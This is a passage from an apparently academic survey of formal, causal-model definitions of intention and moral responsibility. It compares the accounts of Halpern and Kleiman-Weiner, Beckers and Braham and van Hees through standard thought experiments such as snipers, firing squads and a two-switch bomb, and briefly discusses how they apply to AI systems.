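C is a threshold between 0 and 1, which a court would presumably set close to 1. Condition (a) covers results that are almost certain given the act, and condition (b) covers results that are almost certain if the plan succeeds. If the bomb has only a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding, the passengers' deaths have a probability of 0.015 and fail condition (a). But if the bomber collects the insurance, the plane has exploded and the passengers are dead, so the ratio in condition (b) is 1. He therefore obliquely intends the deaths and directly intends the payout, although both are unlikely.

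The formula doesn't use the agent's utilities, which makes it easier to apply once we know that he intended something. But it also doesn't compare his act with the alternatives. In the earlier example, a man can pull a lever to save one of six strangers, and the other five will die whatever he does. If he pulls it, the five deaths are certain, so by condition (a) he obliquely intends them. The less formal definition requires the act to cause the side effect, and the formula needs the same requirement.

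It also needs an exception for people who are trying to prevent something worse. The legal scholar J. C. Smith gave the example of a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause serious injury but that the fire would kill. Smith thought that someone whose purpose is to avoid a result can't obliquely intend it. If the model has separate variables for death and injury, the father obliquely intends the injury under Ashton's formula. If it has a single variable for the child's fate, he even directly intends the injury under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, because injury is the best outcome he thinks possible.

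Ashton also misstates Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's minimality condition by checking only the smaller sets that still contain the outcome in question. For the passengers' deaths, this means checking the deaths alone but not the payout alone. The bomber would have no reason to plant the bomb if the deaths and the payout were both going to happen anyway, but he would still have one if only the deaths were. The restated definition therefore implies that he directly intends the deaths. The original condition checks every smaller set, including the payout alone, and gives the answer Ashton wants, that he does not directly intend them.

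### Seven requirements

The 2021 preprint of *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* lists twelve requirements. Ward and colleagues, who cite the 2022 journal version, list seven and claim that their definition meets all but the one about side effects. The examples so far support most of that claim, with some qualifications.

| Requirement | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Ward and colleagues |
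|---|---|---|
| The agent must foresee that its act can cause the result | partly: an agent can intend a result it can't influence | yes |
| The result need not be likely | yes, but only the best possible result counts | mostly: an unlikely result can drop out when likelier ones explain the choice |
| The agent's own beliefs decide what it foresees | yes | yes |
| Intent doesn't depend on success | yes | yes, if we include contexts that didn't occur |
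| Intending an end includes intending the necessary means | yes, for the steps in the model | yes, for the steps in the model |
| An agent can obliquely intend side effects | no | no |
| Intending a future result requires commitment to future acts | no | only as a fixed policy |

The qualification about success matters for attempted crimes. Ward and colleagues define what an agent intentionally causes in a given context, so an assassin who misses hasn't intentionally caused a death. To convict him of attempted murder, we have to look at the contexts he thought possible in which he hits his target.

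Ashton's formula supplies the missing oblique intent and can be added to either definition, because it needs only the agent's probabilities and an outcome that the agent directly intends. The tests for direct and oblique intent are both subjective, so a system that never predicts the harm it does can't intend it in either sense. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* notes that some learning algorithms choose successful actions without explicitly predicting their results. Recklessness wouldn't cover such a system either, because it too requires awareness of the risk. A court would have to rely on strict liability, which requires only proof of harm, or on negligence, which requires a standard for what the system should have foreseen.

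## Moral responsibility as causation plus knowledge

A driver who speeds to get home and kills a pedestrian didn't want the death and may have thought it unlikely, so he intended it neither directly nor obliquely. We would still hold him responsible because he caused the death and knew that speeding made it more likely. Several formal accounts of moral responsibility use only causation and knowledge, not intention.

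In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers sets out the schema that these accounts share. An agent who does a is responsible for an outcome o if

- the agent had control over doing a,
- doing a caused o, and
- the agent believed that it could have avoided being responsible for o by doing something else.

The schema covers only the consequences of an agent's own acts. It excludes, for example, a captain's responsibility for everything that happens on the ship. Beckers assumes that AI systems control their actions, since he counts any action a program produces when it runs correctly as under the system's control. The accounts therefore differ over what causation is and what the agent must have believed.

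The third condition is circular as it stands. To apply it, we have to know whether the agent would have been responsible if it had acted differently, and responsibility is what we are trying to define. The accounts remove the circularity by replacing the belief about responsibility with a belief about the probability of the outcome. Suppose a definition makes agents responsible only if they knew of an act that would have made the outcome less likely. An agent that knew which act was safest also knew that, if it had chosen that act, it would not have met this requirement and so would not have been responsible. The agent therefore satisfies the third condition, and we can check this without referring to responsibility.

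### Reasonable alternatives

*An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees 2009, a draft of an article published in *Mind* in 2012) uses game theory instead of causal models. Each player chooses a strategy, and the strategies together determine the outcome. A strategy counts as a cause if it passes the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test, taken from the legal scholar Richard Wright. To pass, it must belong to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome but would not have been sufficient without it. In the paper's example, three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger, which any two of them could have done but none could have done alone. Each walker is therefore a necessary element of a sufficient pair, so all three are causes of the rescue.

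The knowledge condition uses what Braham and van Hees call the avoidance potential of a strategy. This is the number of combinations of choices the other players might rationally make in which the strategy would not be a cause of the outcome. A player is responsible if his strategy was a cause and he had an eligible strategy, meaning one we could reasonably have demanded of him, with a higher avoidance potential.

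Suppose two snipers shoot a victim at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. The second sniper was always going to shoot, so the first faced only one possible situation. The first sniper is a cause of the death if he shoots but not if he holds his fire, so the avoidance potential is 0 for shooting and 1 for holding fire. He is therefore responsible, even though he couldn't have saved the victim.

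Eligibility excuses a driver who hands over his car at gunpoint to a man who says he will use it to rob a bank. It also sensibly excuses Bob, who could have saved Tom only by dying. We couldn't reasonably have demanded that of Bob, but perhaps we could have demanded it of Tom's bodyguard. Braham and van Hees leave the question of which demands are reasonable to a separate moral theory.

Their answer to an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit depends on that theory. Three workers vote on whether to give up some pay for a safety device. They will buy it only if majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device works and that the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these claims, so each opposes the purchase, but all three claims win two to one. Pettit held that the group is responsible for the pay cut but none of its members is. Braham and van Hees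 reply that this is right if we can't reasonably ask people to vote against their beliefs. If we can, they say, all three are responsible, because each could have voted no on everything.

### Two accounts in one language

Beckers translates the accounts into causal models to compare them. Let p(a) be the probability, according to the agent's beliefs, that the outcome will happen if the agent does a, and let q(a) be the probability that a will cause the outcome.

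| Definition | Test for causation | What the agent must have believed |
|---|---|---|
| Braham and van Hees, as translated | direct NESS | q(a) > q(a′) for some alternative a′ |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, as translated | modified HP | p(a) > p(a′) for some alternative a′ |
| Beckers | CNESS | p(a) > p(a′) for some a′, or p(a) = p(a′) and q(a) > q(a′) |

The first translation replaces a count of situations with probabilities and drops eligibility, so the driver who gives up his car at gunpoint counts as responsible for the robbery. Beckers can accept this, because he considers costs only when he moves from responsibility to blame. The second translation omits cost and intention, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner never proposed it as a definition of moral responsibility.

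All three definitions use the agent's actual beliefs, so the doctor who was too lazy to read about a drug's dangers isn't responsible for his patient's death if he sincerely thought the drug harmless. Beckers's 2019 talk slides, *Formalizing the Causal Conditions for Moral Responsibility*, list the beliefs of a "reasonable" agent as future work. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) similarly criticizes other frameworks for not accounting for what agents can be expected to know.

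### NESS and CNESS

In a causal model, a set of facts is sufficient for Y = y if Y takes the value y whatever values we give to all the other variables. X = x directly NESS-causes Y = y if there is a set of other facts W = w, possibly empty, such that

1. X = x, W = w and Y = y all actually happened;
2. X = x and W = w together are sufficient for Y = y;
3. W = w without X = x is not sufficient for Y = y.

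X = x NESS-causes Y = y along a path if a chain of direct NESS-causes leads from X = x to Y = y through the variables on that path.

Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, adds a requirement that the cause make a difference. X = x CNESS-causes Y = y if

1. X = x NESS-causes Y = y along some path, and
2. there is another value x′ such that, if X had been x′, then X = x′ would not have NESS-caused Y = y along that path or along any path made up only of variables on it.

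The cause therefore has to make a difference to how the outcome came about, but not necessarily to whether it did.

For the simultaneous snipers, let A1 and A2 be 1 if the first and second snipers shoot, and let V be 1 if the victim dies, so V = A1 or A2. A1 = 1 is sufficient by itself for V = 1, and the empty set is not, so the first sniper's shot directly NESS-causes the death. Holding his fire would not have caused the death, so his shot is also a CNESS-cause. The same is true of the second sniper's shot. Under the modified HP definition, each shot is only part of a cause, which Beckers treats as enough.

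If the first sniper is faster, the victim collapses and the second bullet misses. This case has the same model as the one in which Suzy's rock arrives before Billy's. H1 and H2 represent the bullets hitting, with H1 = A1, V = H1 or H2, and H2 = 1 only when A2 = 1 and H1 = 0. In the actual situation, every sufficient set for V = 1 contains H1 = 1, which is sufficient alone. A1 = 1 is therefore never a necessary element, so under the direct test the faster sniper's shot did not cause the death. NESS corrects this with the chain from A1 to H1 to V. The slower sniper's shot doesn't directly NESS-cause anything, so it starts no chain and is not a cause of the death. Braham and van Hees would count both shots as causes, because their game includes the snipers' strategies but not the bullets.

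NESS gives the wrong result if the first sniper doesn't shoot and the second one kills the victim. The first sniper's not shooting (A1 = 0) makes H1 = 0. The set {A2 = 1, H1 = 0} is sufficient for H2 = 1, and H1 = 0 is a necessary element of that set. H2 = 1 is then sufficient for V = 1. So by NESS, the first sniper caused the death by not shooting. If he wrongly believed that he was holding a flare gun and that a warning shot would have made the victim duck, he would even count as responsible for the death.

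CNESS avoids this because the first sniper's not shooting fails the second requirement. If he had shot, his shot would have caused the death through A1, H1 and V, which are all on the original path. The faster sniper's shot in the previous case still meets the requirement, because his not shooting would have led to the death through H2, which is not on the path from his shot.

### Where CNESS and the HP definition disagree

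A prisoner dies (D = 1) if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C shoots:

D = 1 if A = 1 and B = 1, or if C = 1; otherwise D = 0

A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots the prisoner with another gun. Loading the gun is not a cause of his death under any of the tests. But suppose C shoots only because B doesn't, so C = 1 − B. If we change A from 1 to 0 and B from 0 to 1, B's gun is empty and C doesn't shoot, so the prisoner lives. Changing only one of them doesn't save him. Loading the gun is therefore part of a cause under the modified HP definition, even though nobody fired that gun. It is not a cause under NESS or CNESS, because A = 1 could be a necessary element of a sufficient set only if the set also contained B = 1, which didn't happen.

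In an example that Beckers takes from Rosenberg and Glymour, the HP definition misses a cause. A gang leader orders his gang to join him in a murder, and they all shoot at once. For a single member, let L be 1 if the leader shoots and M be 1 if the member does:

M = L

V = L or M

The death depends only on the leader's shot, because nobody else shoots unless he does. The member's shot makes no difference while the leader still shoots, and the minimality condition AC3 rules out the two shots as a joint cause. Under the HP definition, therefore, only the leader's shot is a cause. Under CNESS, both shots are causes, because the member's shot was sufficient by itself.

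CNESS has a problem of its own, which we can see from an example in Beckers's 2019 slides. Jones injects a patient with a drug, hoping to kill him, and the patient dies of an allergic reaction. Jones doesn't know that the patient was about to die of a disease that the drug treats. Let I be 1 if Jones gives the injection, R be 1 if there is a reaction, and V be 1 if the patient dies:

R = I

V = 1 if R = 1 or I = 0; otherwise V = 0

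Beckers held that Jones is responsible, and pointed out that NESS counts the injection as a cause while counterfactual definitions don't. CNESS, which he adopted later, doesn't count it either, because not injecting the patient would have caused the death directly, along a path from I to V that contains no new variable.

Suppose we add a man behind the curtain who will shoot the patient if Jones doesn't inject him, and let his shot replace the disease in the equation for V. The alternative route to death then has its own variable, and CNESS counts the injection as a cause. The HP definition's result changes in the same way. In 2019, Beckers objected to the HP definition because adding an intermediate event was enough to change whether Jones counts as responsible. The same objection applies to CNESS. Adding a variable for the progress of the disease, instead of the man, would change the results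 in the same way.

| Possible cause | Direct NESS | NESS | Modified HP | CNESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| either of two simultaneous shots | yes | yes | in part | yes |
| the faster sniper's shot | no | yes | yes | yes |
| the slower sniper's shot | no | no | no | no |
| not shooting, when the other sniper kills | no | yes | no | no |
| loading the gun, when C shoots because B doesn't | no | no | in part | no |
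| the gang member's shot | yes | yes | no | yes |
| the injection, with no variable for the disease | no | yes | no | no |
| the injection, with a variable for the disease | no | yes | yes | yes |

Beckers has since moved to another test, which he calls "novel and improved" in *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2024). *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers 2025) defines causation as counterfactual dependence in some structural simplification of the model. He now starts from the purpose that causal statements serve, whereas his 2023 argument for CNESS consisted mainly of test cases that a definition should get right.

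There is reason to be wary of them. Andreas and Günther have proposed seven definitions of causation over seven papers, and *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (Beckers 2026) shows that they changed their minds about several of the examples they had used as evidence. The schema would allow Beckers to replace CNESS with his newer test, but he would then have to recheck every verdict on responsibility.

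### The bomb with two switches

The knowledge conditions give different results when an act makes an outcome more likely but makes the agent less likely to be its cause. In Beckers's example, two assassins each control a switch connected to a bomb with three detonators. The first detonator works if only switch 1 is on, the second if only switch 2 is on, and the third whenever switch 1 is on. The second assassin thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the first will turn on switch 1, and he turns on switch 2. The first assassin leaves switch 1 off, and the second detonator sets off the bomb.

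| Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Working detonators | Does the second assassin's choice cause the explosion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| off (0.4) | on | second | yes |
| on (0.6) | on | third | no |
| off (0.4) | off | none | no explosion |
| on (0.6) | off | first and third | yes |

In the last row, leaving switch 2 off allows the first detonator to work. The third detonator would have been enough on its own, so the explosion has two sufficient causes, as with the simultaneous snipers. By turning on switch 2, the second assassin therefore raised the probability of an explosion from 0.6 to 1, but lowered the probability of causing one from 0.6 to 0.4.

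Braham and van Hees's condition, as translated, implies that he isn't responsible, because he chose the act that was less likely to cause the explosion. This is clearly wrong, since he made certain that the bomb would go off. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's condition correctly implies that he is responsible.

### When everyone is certain

Suppose ten marksmen, all with live ammunition, execute a prisoner. Each is certain that the other nine will shoot and that the prisoner will die even if he himself refuses. For each marksman, p is 1 whether he shoots or refuses, so nobody is responsible under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's condition. If each had thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that the prisoner would survive without his shot, all ten would be responsible.

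Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's own measure has no such jump, but it rises only from zero to one in a million, which is hardly better. Adding intention doesn't help either, because a marksman who shoots to avoid punishment, certain that the prisoner will die anyway, doesn't intend to affect whether the prisoner dies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner could treat the squad as a single agent, as they did with the fishermen. If a joint refusal had zero cost, the Shapley value would then give each man a tenth of the blame.

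Definitions based on alternative possibilities have a similar difficulty even without certainty. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025), a responsibility gap arises when nobody had a strategy that would have prevented the decision. In an example from Jiang and Naumov, two factories each hold 20 kg of a pollutant. There is a gap even when only one of them breaks the rule, because neither could have ensured alone that the rule was kept.

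Beckers considers it unacceptable that nobody in the squad is responsible. His own definition adds that an agent who can't make the outcome less likely must still avoid causing it when he can. Each marksman was certain to be a cause if he shot and certain not to be one if he refused, so all ten are responsible. Ben's blameworthiness for the collapse of the fish stock was 0, but the definition also makes him responsible for it, because his overfishing and Anna's were together sufficient for the collapse.

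But this step also makes the definition apply to people we wouldn't hold responsible. In an example from the 2009 draft, Joan would like to go to a wedding with two friends. One of them is going to a concert whatever she does, and the other will go to the wedding only if all three go. So Joan goes to the cinema with the second friend. Braham and van Hees say that she is responsible for missing the wedding herself, but not for the fact that the three friends weren't at the wedding together. Their definition implies that she is responsible for that too, because her going to the cinema was sufficient for the three not to be at the wedding together, and if she had gone to the wedding alone she would not have been a cause of that outcome. Her situation has the same structure as the first sniper's, so any definition that uses only causes and probabilities must treat the two cases alike.

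Beckers can reply that Joan is responsible but not to blame, since he allows responsibility for harmless outcomes. This reply is consistent, but it suggests that we are confident about the firing squad partly because shooting a prisoner is wrong, and none of these definitions represents that wrongness.

### Degrees of responsibility

To measure an agent's degree of responsibility, Beckers compares the act a with the best alternative, a″. This is the act that makes the outcome least likely or, if several acts do so equally, the one among them that is least likely to cause it. If the agent is responsible at all, the degree is

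d = p(a) − p(a″) + α × max(0, q(a) − q(a″))

The weight α represents the importance of causing the outcome relative to making it more likely. Beckers doesn't give it a value.

Beckers applies the formula to two snipers who act simultaneously, one known to be reliable and the other to lose his nerve. Suppose, with invented figures, that each sniper knows the reliable one shoots 90 per cent of the time and the nervous one 10 per cent, and that both shoot. For each of them, p and q are 1 for shooting, and q is 0 for holding fire. Without the reliable sniper's shot, the victim had a 0.1 chance of dying, so the reliable sniper's degree of responsibility is (1 − 0.1) + α × 1 = 0.9 + α. Without the nervous sniper's shot, that chance was 0.9, so the nervous sniper's degree is (1 − 0.9) + α × 1 = 0.1 + α. Beckers notes that ranking the reliable sniper as more responsible agrees with judgments reported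 by Kirfel and Lagnado. With α = 0.5, the degrees are 1.4 and 0.6, so this measure, unlike the others, can exceed 1.

For the man who turned on switch 2, the degree is (1 − 0.6) + α × 0 = 0.4, because his act made him less likely to cause the explosion. For each of the ten marksmen, it is α. A marksman is therefore more responsible than the bomber if and only if α is greater than 0.4. The size of the squad makes no difference, whereas under the Shapley value a marksman in a squad of a hundred would get only a hundredth of the blame.

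### Should the outcome come first?

Beckers ranks the two probabilities strictly, so the probability of causing the outcome matters only when the probabilities of the outcome are equal. Any way of combining them must always leave the agent at least one blameless choice, because the schema requires that he be able to avoid responsibility. Holding him responsible whenever he could have lowered either probability gives the right verdicts on the bomber and the firing squad, but it fails this requirement. The second assassin would be responsible if he turned switch 2 on, and also if he left it off and the bomb exploded anyway, since turning it on would have made him less likely to be the cause.

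The bomb example supports putting the outcome first, but it shows only that an agent who makes a disaster much more likely isn't excused by being less likely to be its cause. A strict ranking also implies that an agent who makes a death very slightly less likely can cause it himself without being responsible.

Suppose one of the ten marksmen believes that if he refuses to shoot, an officer will inspect the body and make sure the prisoner is dead, but that if all ten shoot, nobody will check. He puts the probability of death at 1 if he refuses and 0.999 if he shoots. He shoots because he enjoys it, and the prisoner dies. Since he believed that shooting made the death less likely, he isn't responsible, and his degree of responsibility is 0. If the two probabilities had been equal, the degree would have been α.

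We can remove this jump by taking a weighted sum of the probabilities instead of ranking them. An agent is then responsible if his act caused the outcome and some alternative had a lower value of p + βq, where β is a fixed weight. The man who turned on switch 2 is responsible if 1 + 0.4β is greater than 0.6 + 0.6β, which holds when β is less than 2. The ten marksmen are responsible whenever β is above 0, and the one who enjoys shooting is responsible whenever β is above about 0.001. Any β between about 0.001 and 2 gives the verdicts we want in all three cases, and the agent always has a blameless choice, the act with the lowest total.

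The choice of β is a moral one, like the choice of N for blameworthiness. A β near 0 suits someone who thinks we should mainly prevent deaths, whoever causes them, while a high β suits someone who thinks killing is much worse than letting others kill. But anyone who chooses a β above 2 must excuse the man who made sure that the bomb went off.

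## What philosophical accounts of responsibility require beyond the models

The marksmen in the firing squad were certain that the prisoner would die whatever each of them did. Philosophers have debated such cases since *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) argued against the principle that a person is responsible for what he has done only if he could have done otherwise.

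### Jones and Black

In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version of his example, Jones poisons Smith for reasons of his own, so Black, who would otherwise have persuaded him to shoot Smith, does nothing. Let JP be 1 if Jones poisons Smith, BP be 1 if Black persuades Jones, JS be 1 if Jones shoots, and SD be 1 if Smith dies:

BP = 1 − JP

JS = BP

SD = JP or JS

Holding BP at its actual value of 0, as we did with Billy's throw, shows that the poisoning caused Smith's death. Jones also intended the death, at least if he would rather poison Smith than shoot him. But if Jones thinks Black would succeed with probability b, poisoning Smith raises the probability of the death by only 1 − b. With no costs, Jones's degree of blameworthiness is therefore 1 − b, which is 1 if he has never heard of Black and 0 if he is certain of Black's power.

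Frankfurt concluded that Jones bears exactly the responsibility he would have borne without Black. Black made the result unavoidable, but he had no part in leading Jones to act, and we could remove him from the story without changing anything that happened. This doesn't conflict with the score of a Jones who knows nothing about Black, as long as we use Jones's own beliefs. (If we used a fully informed observer's, his score would fall to 0.)

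The conflict arises when Jones knows that the outcome will happen whatever he does. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that his degree of blameworthiness is then 0, and defend this with the example of an election. Jones votes for Smith, but the army will install Smith if he loses. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find it reasonable that Jones has no blameworthiness for the result if the army is certain to succeed, but add that nobody could reasonably be certain of this.

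The addition doesn't help much, because if Jones is 99 per cent sure that Black would intervene, his degree of blameworthiness is still only 0.01. A low score is also easier to accept in the election example than in the poisoning example, since there is nothing wrong with voting for Smith. They could reply that blameworthiness is only one part of moral responsibility, and that Jones caused and intended the death. But they also write that his moral responsibility rises with his blameworthiness, so Black's power would still partly excuse him.

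Philosophers disagree about this Jones too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), Neil Levy holds that we can blame someone only if he believed he had alternatives. Carolina Sartorio holds that we can blame even someone who knew he had none, as long as this knowledge didn't affect his deliberation.

We can defend the old principle by looking for something that Jones could still have avoided. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* calls this the "flicker of freedom" response. Black needs some sign that Jones is about to decide otherwise, and Jones could have given that sign. In a causal model, we can choose a narrower outcome, such as "Smith dies of poison", for which Jones's blameworthiness is 1 however powerful Black is. But in Frankfurt's original story, Black would make Jones perform the same act, so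 the only thing Jones could have avoided is doing it on his own initiative.

*Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* defends the principle more directly, arguing that these stories give us no good reason to change our minds if we start out thinking that responsibility requires an alternative. Adding a variable to the model will not settle this, because the score measures the difference Jones expected to make, while Frankfurt thinks responsibility depends on why Jones acted.

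Beckers agrees with Frankfurt that Jones is responsible if he is unaware of Black, because the poisoning caused the death and Jones believed that the death depended on it. Beckers doesn't discuss the case where Jones is certain about Black, but we can derive that Jones is then responsible to degree α. Smith's death has probability 1 whether or not Jones poisons him, but under the equations above, poisoning him CNESS-causes the death and not poisoning him wouldn't.

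But as with the fatal injection, an extra variable changes the result. If the model has a variable between JP and SD for whether the poison enters Smith's body, not poisoning would also have been a cause of the death. Jones then couldn't have lowered either probability, so he isn't responsible.

### Two men under the same threat

The cost formula handles another pair of cases in Frankfurt's article badly. Jones has already decided to do something when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty if he doesn't. In the first version, he panics, forgets his decision and acts out of fear. In the second, he takes the threat seriously and would have given in to it, but he acts on his original decision. Frankfurt excuses Jones in the first version and holds him fully responsible in the second.

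If the penalty would have cost 90 and N = 100, both men have a blameworthiness score of 0.1. They have the same options, the same preferences and, under the formal definition, the same intentions. The model represents whatever moved them to act only as a background variable.

We can bring it into the model. Let D be 1 if Jones had decided to act, T be 1 if he is threatened, F be 1 if fear moves him, R be 1 if his own reasons move him, and A be 1 if he acts. In both versions, A = F or R. The other equations differ:

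- The man who panics: F = T, and R = 1 only if D = 1 and F = 0.
- The man who stays calm: R = D, and F = 1 only if T = 1 and R = 0.

Under the modified HP definition, the threat caused the first man's act and the earlier decision caused the second man's. We could therefore reduce blame because of a cost only when the prospect of that cost was among the causes of the act. This is close to Frankfurt's proposed principle that a person isn't responsible if he acted only because he couldn't have done otherwise. The omission can be repaired, although, as Frankfurt admits, it may be very hard to find out which motive led to the act.

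### Control

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner set free will aside in a footnote and assume that agents always have choices. Beckers counts an AI system as in control whenever its program runs correctly. Fischer and Ravizza (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, also require the act to come from a mechanism, such as ordinary deliberation, that is the agent's own and responds to reasons.

Coates and Swenson (2012) explain in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* that a reasons-responsive agent must recognise reasons in an understandable pattern, including some moral ones. Someone who thinks $1,000 is too much for a football ticket but sees no objection to paying $2,000 hasn't grasped the reason. The agent must also be able to act on reasons, but this requires only one possible situation in which the same mechanism is at work, he has sufficient reason to do otherwise, and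 he does so.

Coates and Swenson give the example of Marcia, who promised to collect a friend from the airport but was too depressed to leave the couch. She knew that she ought to go, and she would have got up for a million dollars or a fire, so she meets the standard for responsibility. Thomas breaks the same promise because he wants to watch a film he has already seen many times. Coates and Swenson hold him more responsible than Marcia because a smaller change in his situation would have led him to keep the promise.

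Much of this fits into a causal model. We represent the mechanism by two equations, one for which reasons the agent recognises and one for how he responds to them. We then hold both equations fixed, intervene on the reasons and see what changes. If $100 would have changed Thomas's decision but it would have taken $10,000 to change Marcia's (invented figures), we have a rough measure of the difference between them.

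The same test explains why Jones is in control despite Black. Jones's own deliberation might well have responded to a good reason not to poison Smith. Black would then have replaced that deliberation with another mechanism, so we leave him out of the test, much as we held BP at 0 to show causation.

But someone has to decide what the mechanism is. Coates and Swenson take Marcia's mechanism to be her depressed deliberation. If we took it to be deliberation in general, we could ask what she would have done when she was not depressed, and she would seem as responsible as Thomas.

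Ownership is harder to express, because it depends on the mechanism's history and on how the agent sees himself. *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* discusses Plum, whom others manipulate into acting. Fischer excuses Plum if the manipulation is direct and immediate, because the mechanism then isn't his own. He doesn't excuse Plum if someone arranged the causes at the beginning of Plum's life. A model could include variables for these histories, but it wouldn't specify which of them makes a mechanism someone's own.

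A correctly running program can fail all of these tests. For example, a delivery robot that follows a fixed route whatever is in its way has control in Beckers's sense. Only its lack of beliefs keeps it from being responsible for what it hits. Beckers chose this minimal condition to avoid the debate about free will. That is a fair restriction of scope, but it means that calling a machine "responsible" implies less than it would for a person.

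### Ill will and disregard

In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), P. F. Strawson connected responsibility to reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude. Mason (2013) explains in *Attitudes, Reactive* that these attitudes respond to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show one another. If someone steps on your toe on a crowded bus, it matters a great deal whether he stumbled or meant to hurt you.

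Costs capture some of this. If leaving the couch would have cost Marcia 60 and Thomas 5, with N = 100, they score 0.4 and 0.95. But people with very different attitudes can have equal scores. Suppose three landlords each know that a faulty boiler has a 0.2 chance of making the tenant ill. A repair would remove the risk and cost 10, but none of them repairs it. With N = 100, each has a blameworthiness of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for the tenant's illness.

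| Value to him of her illness | Leaving the boiler | Repairing it | What he intends | Risk above which he would repair it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −4 | −10 | to save money | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −10 | to save money | never |
| 50 | 10 | −10 | to save money and make her ill | never |

The definition of intention identifies the landlord who wants his tenant to fall ill, but it doesn't distinguish one who cares about her a little from one who doesn't care at all. That difference appears in their utilities. If a decent landlord would assign her illness a utility of −200, he would repair the boiler whenever the risk exceeded 0.05, and we could measure how far each of these landlords falls short of that standard. So the models already contain much of what they need to represent disregard, but they lack the standard of decency itself.

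The models leave out contempt that doesn't affect what someone would do. A deeper disagreement is about what it means to hold someone responsible. On Strawson's view, it means being ready to feel resentment or gratitude towards them, and a number from a model can at most help us decide whether those feelings are justified.

### When ignorance is no excuse

A landlord who had never thought about the boiler would score 0 if judged by his own beliefs. In a 1983 paper, Holly Smith used the term "benighting act" for an earlier act that leaves someone ignorant when it matters. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John throws away a treadmill's operating booklet without reading it. He later presses what he thinks is a light switch and starts the treadmill while Mary is standing on it, breaking her arm.

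Many philosophers would say that John is to blame for the injury only if he is to blame for throwing away the booklet. But if blame requires awareness, he is to blame for throwing it away only if he knew at the time that it was wrong. If he didn't, we have to look for an earlier fault. The search ends only when we find an act that he knew was wrong, and often there may be none. FitzPatrick, in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, replies that ignorance can be culpable without any such act, because people can fail to inform themselves by voluntarily exercising their vices.

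Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner stop the regress at once by giving the agent the probabilities he should have had, as with the doctor who did not read the warnings. How much he should have known is a separate question. *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (Rosen 1999) describes Ed, who strays onto private land although he has been watching for signs. He could have checked his route at the municipal office, but Rosen thinks we can demand only ordinary prudence. If a careful walker would have put the chance of trespassing at 0.02, Ed's degree of blameworthiness is roughly 0.02, whereas it would be 1 if he were held to the standard of someone who had checked the records.

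Judging people by the beliefs a reasonable person would have held can also excuse someone who is to blame. In a later example of Rosen's, Dorfman poisons his wife with arsenic from a chemist who is notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. If a reasonable person would have given the powder a 0.05 chance of being arsenic, Dorfman's blameworthiness is 0.05 by reasonable beliefs and 1 by his own. Taking the higher of the two scores easily repairs this fault, since it gives the right answer for both Dorfman and the doctor.

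The formalism rules out moral ignorance as an excuse by stipulation, because its probabilities concern facts and the modeller decides which outcomes are bad. Rosen imagines a Sumerian lord who separates enslaved families and, like everyone around him, sees nothing wrong in it. He argues that the lord isn't blameworthy, because only a moral genius could have recognised that the practice was wrong. Yet if the lord could have kept a family together at no cost, his blameworthiness score for separating them is 1.

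Some philosophers would welcome that result because they think someone deserves blame if he knows about the features that make his act wrong, even if he doesn't recognise it as wrong. We could add the lord's moral beliefs to the model, but the two sides disagree about whether those beliefs should lower his score.

### Luck

Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams asked in the 1970s whether luck can change how much blame someone deserves. In one of Nagel's examples, a would-be murderer fails because a bird flies into the path of his bullet. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, he is as blameworthy as if he had succeeded, because blameworthiness depends only on what was probable beforehand. But by Beckers's definition, he isn't responsible for a death, because he caused none. Beckers notes that the slower sniper's act, which also caused no death, is still blameworthy.

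Each definition implies a position on moral luck, depending on whether it includes causation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, Michael Zimmerman denies that even foreseen consequences add to the blame someone deserves for deciding to do wrong. People who disagree with him will want causation to count in the final judgment. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't have to choose, because they give no formula for combining causation with blameworthiness.

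Their score does depend partly on luck in circumstances. Suppose two poisoners act from the same motives, and each has a Black ready to step in if he doesn't act. One knows that his Black would succeed with probability 0.99, and the other knows that his would succeed with probability 0.3. The first poisoner scores 0.01 and the second scores 0.7, only because the two Blacks differ in ability, even though neither Black did anything.

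Williams also described the "agent-regret" of a driver who kills someone through no fault of his own. Rosen holds that such a driver may rightly feel terrible, but that nobody should hold the harm against him. Beckers's definition counts the driver as responsible, however carefully he drove, if he believed that staying at home would have made a death even slightly less likely. Since Beckers separates responsibility from blame, his definition may fit agent-regret better than guilt. But a driver who had never considered the risk would presumably feel the same regret, yet would not count as responsible.

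## How closely the definitions match people's judgments

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) uses two cases to introduce experiments on how much outcomes affect people's moral judgments, whether or not they should. Hal and Peter get drunk at the same bar, drive home through snow and lose control of their cars. Hal hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine under Massachusetts law. Peter hits a young girl and faces at least two and a half years in prison.

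### Wrongness, blame and punishment

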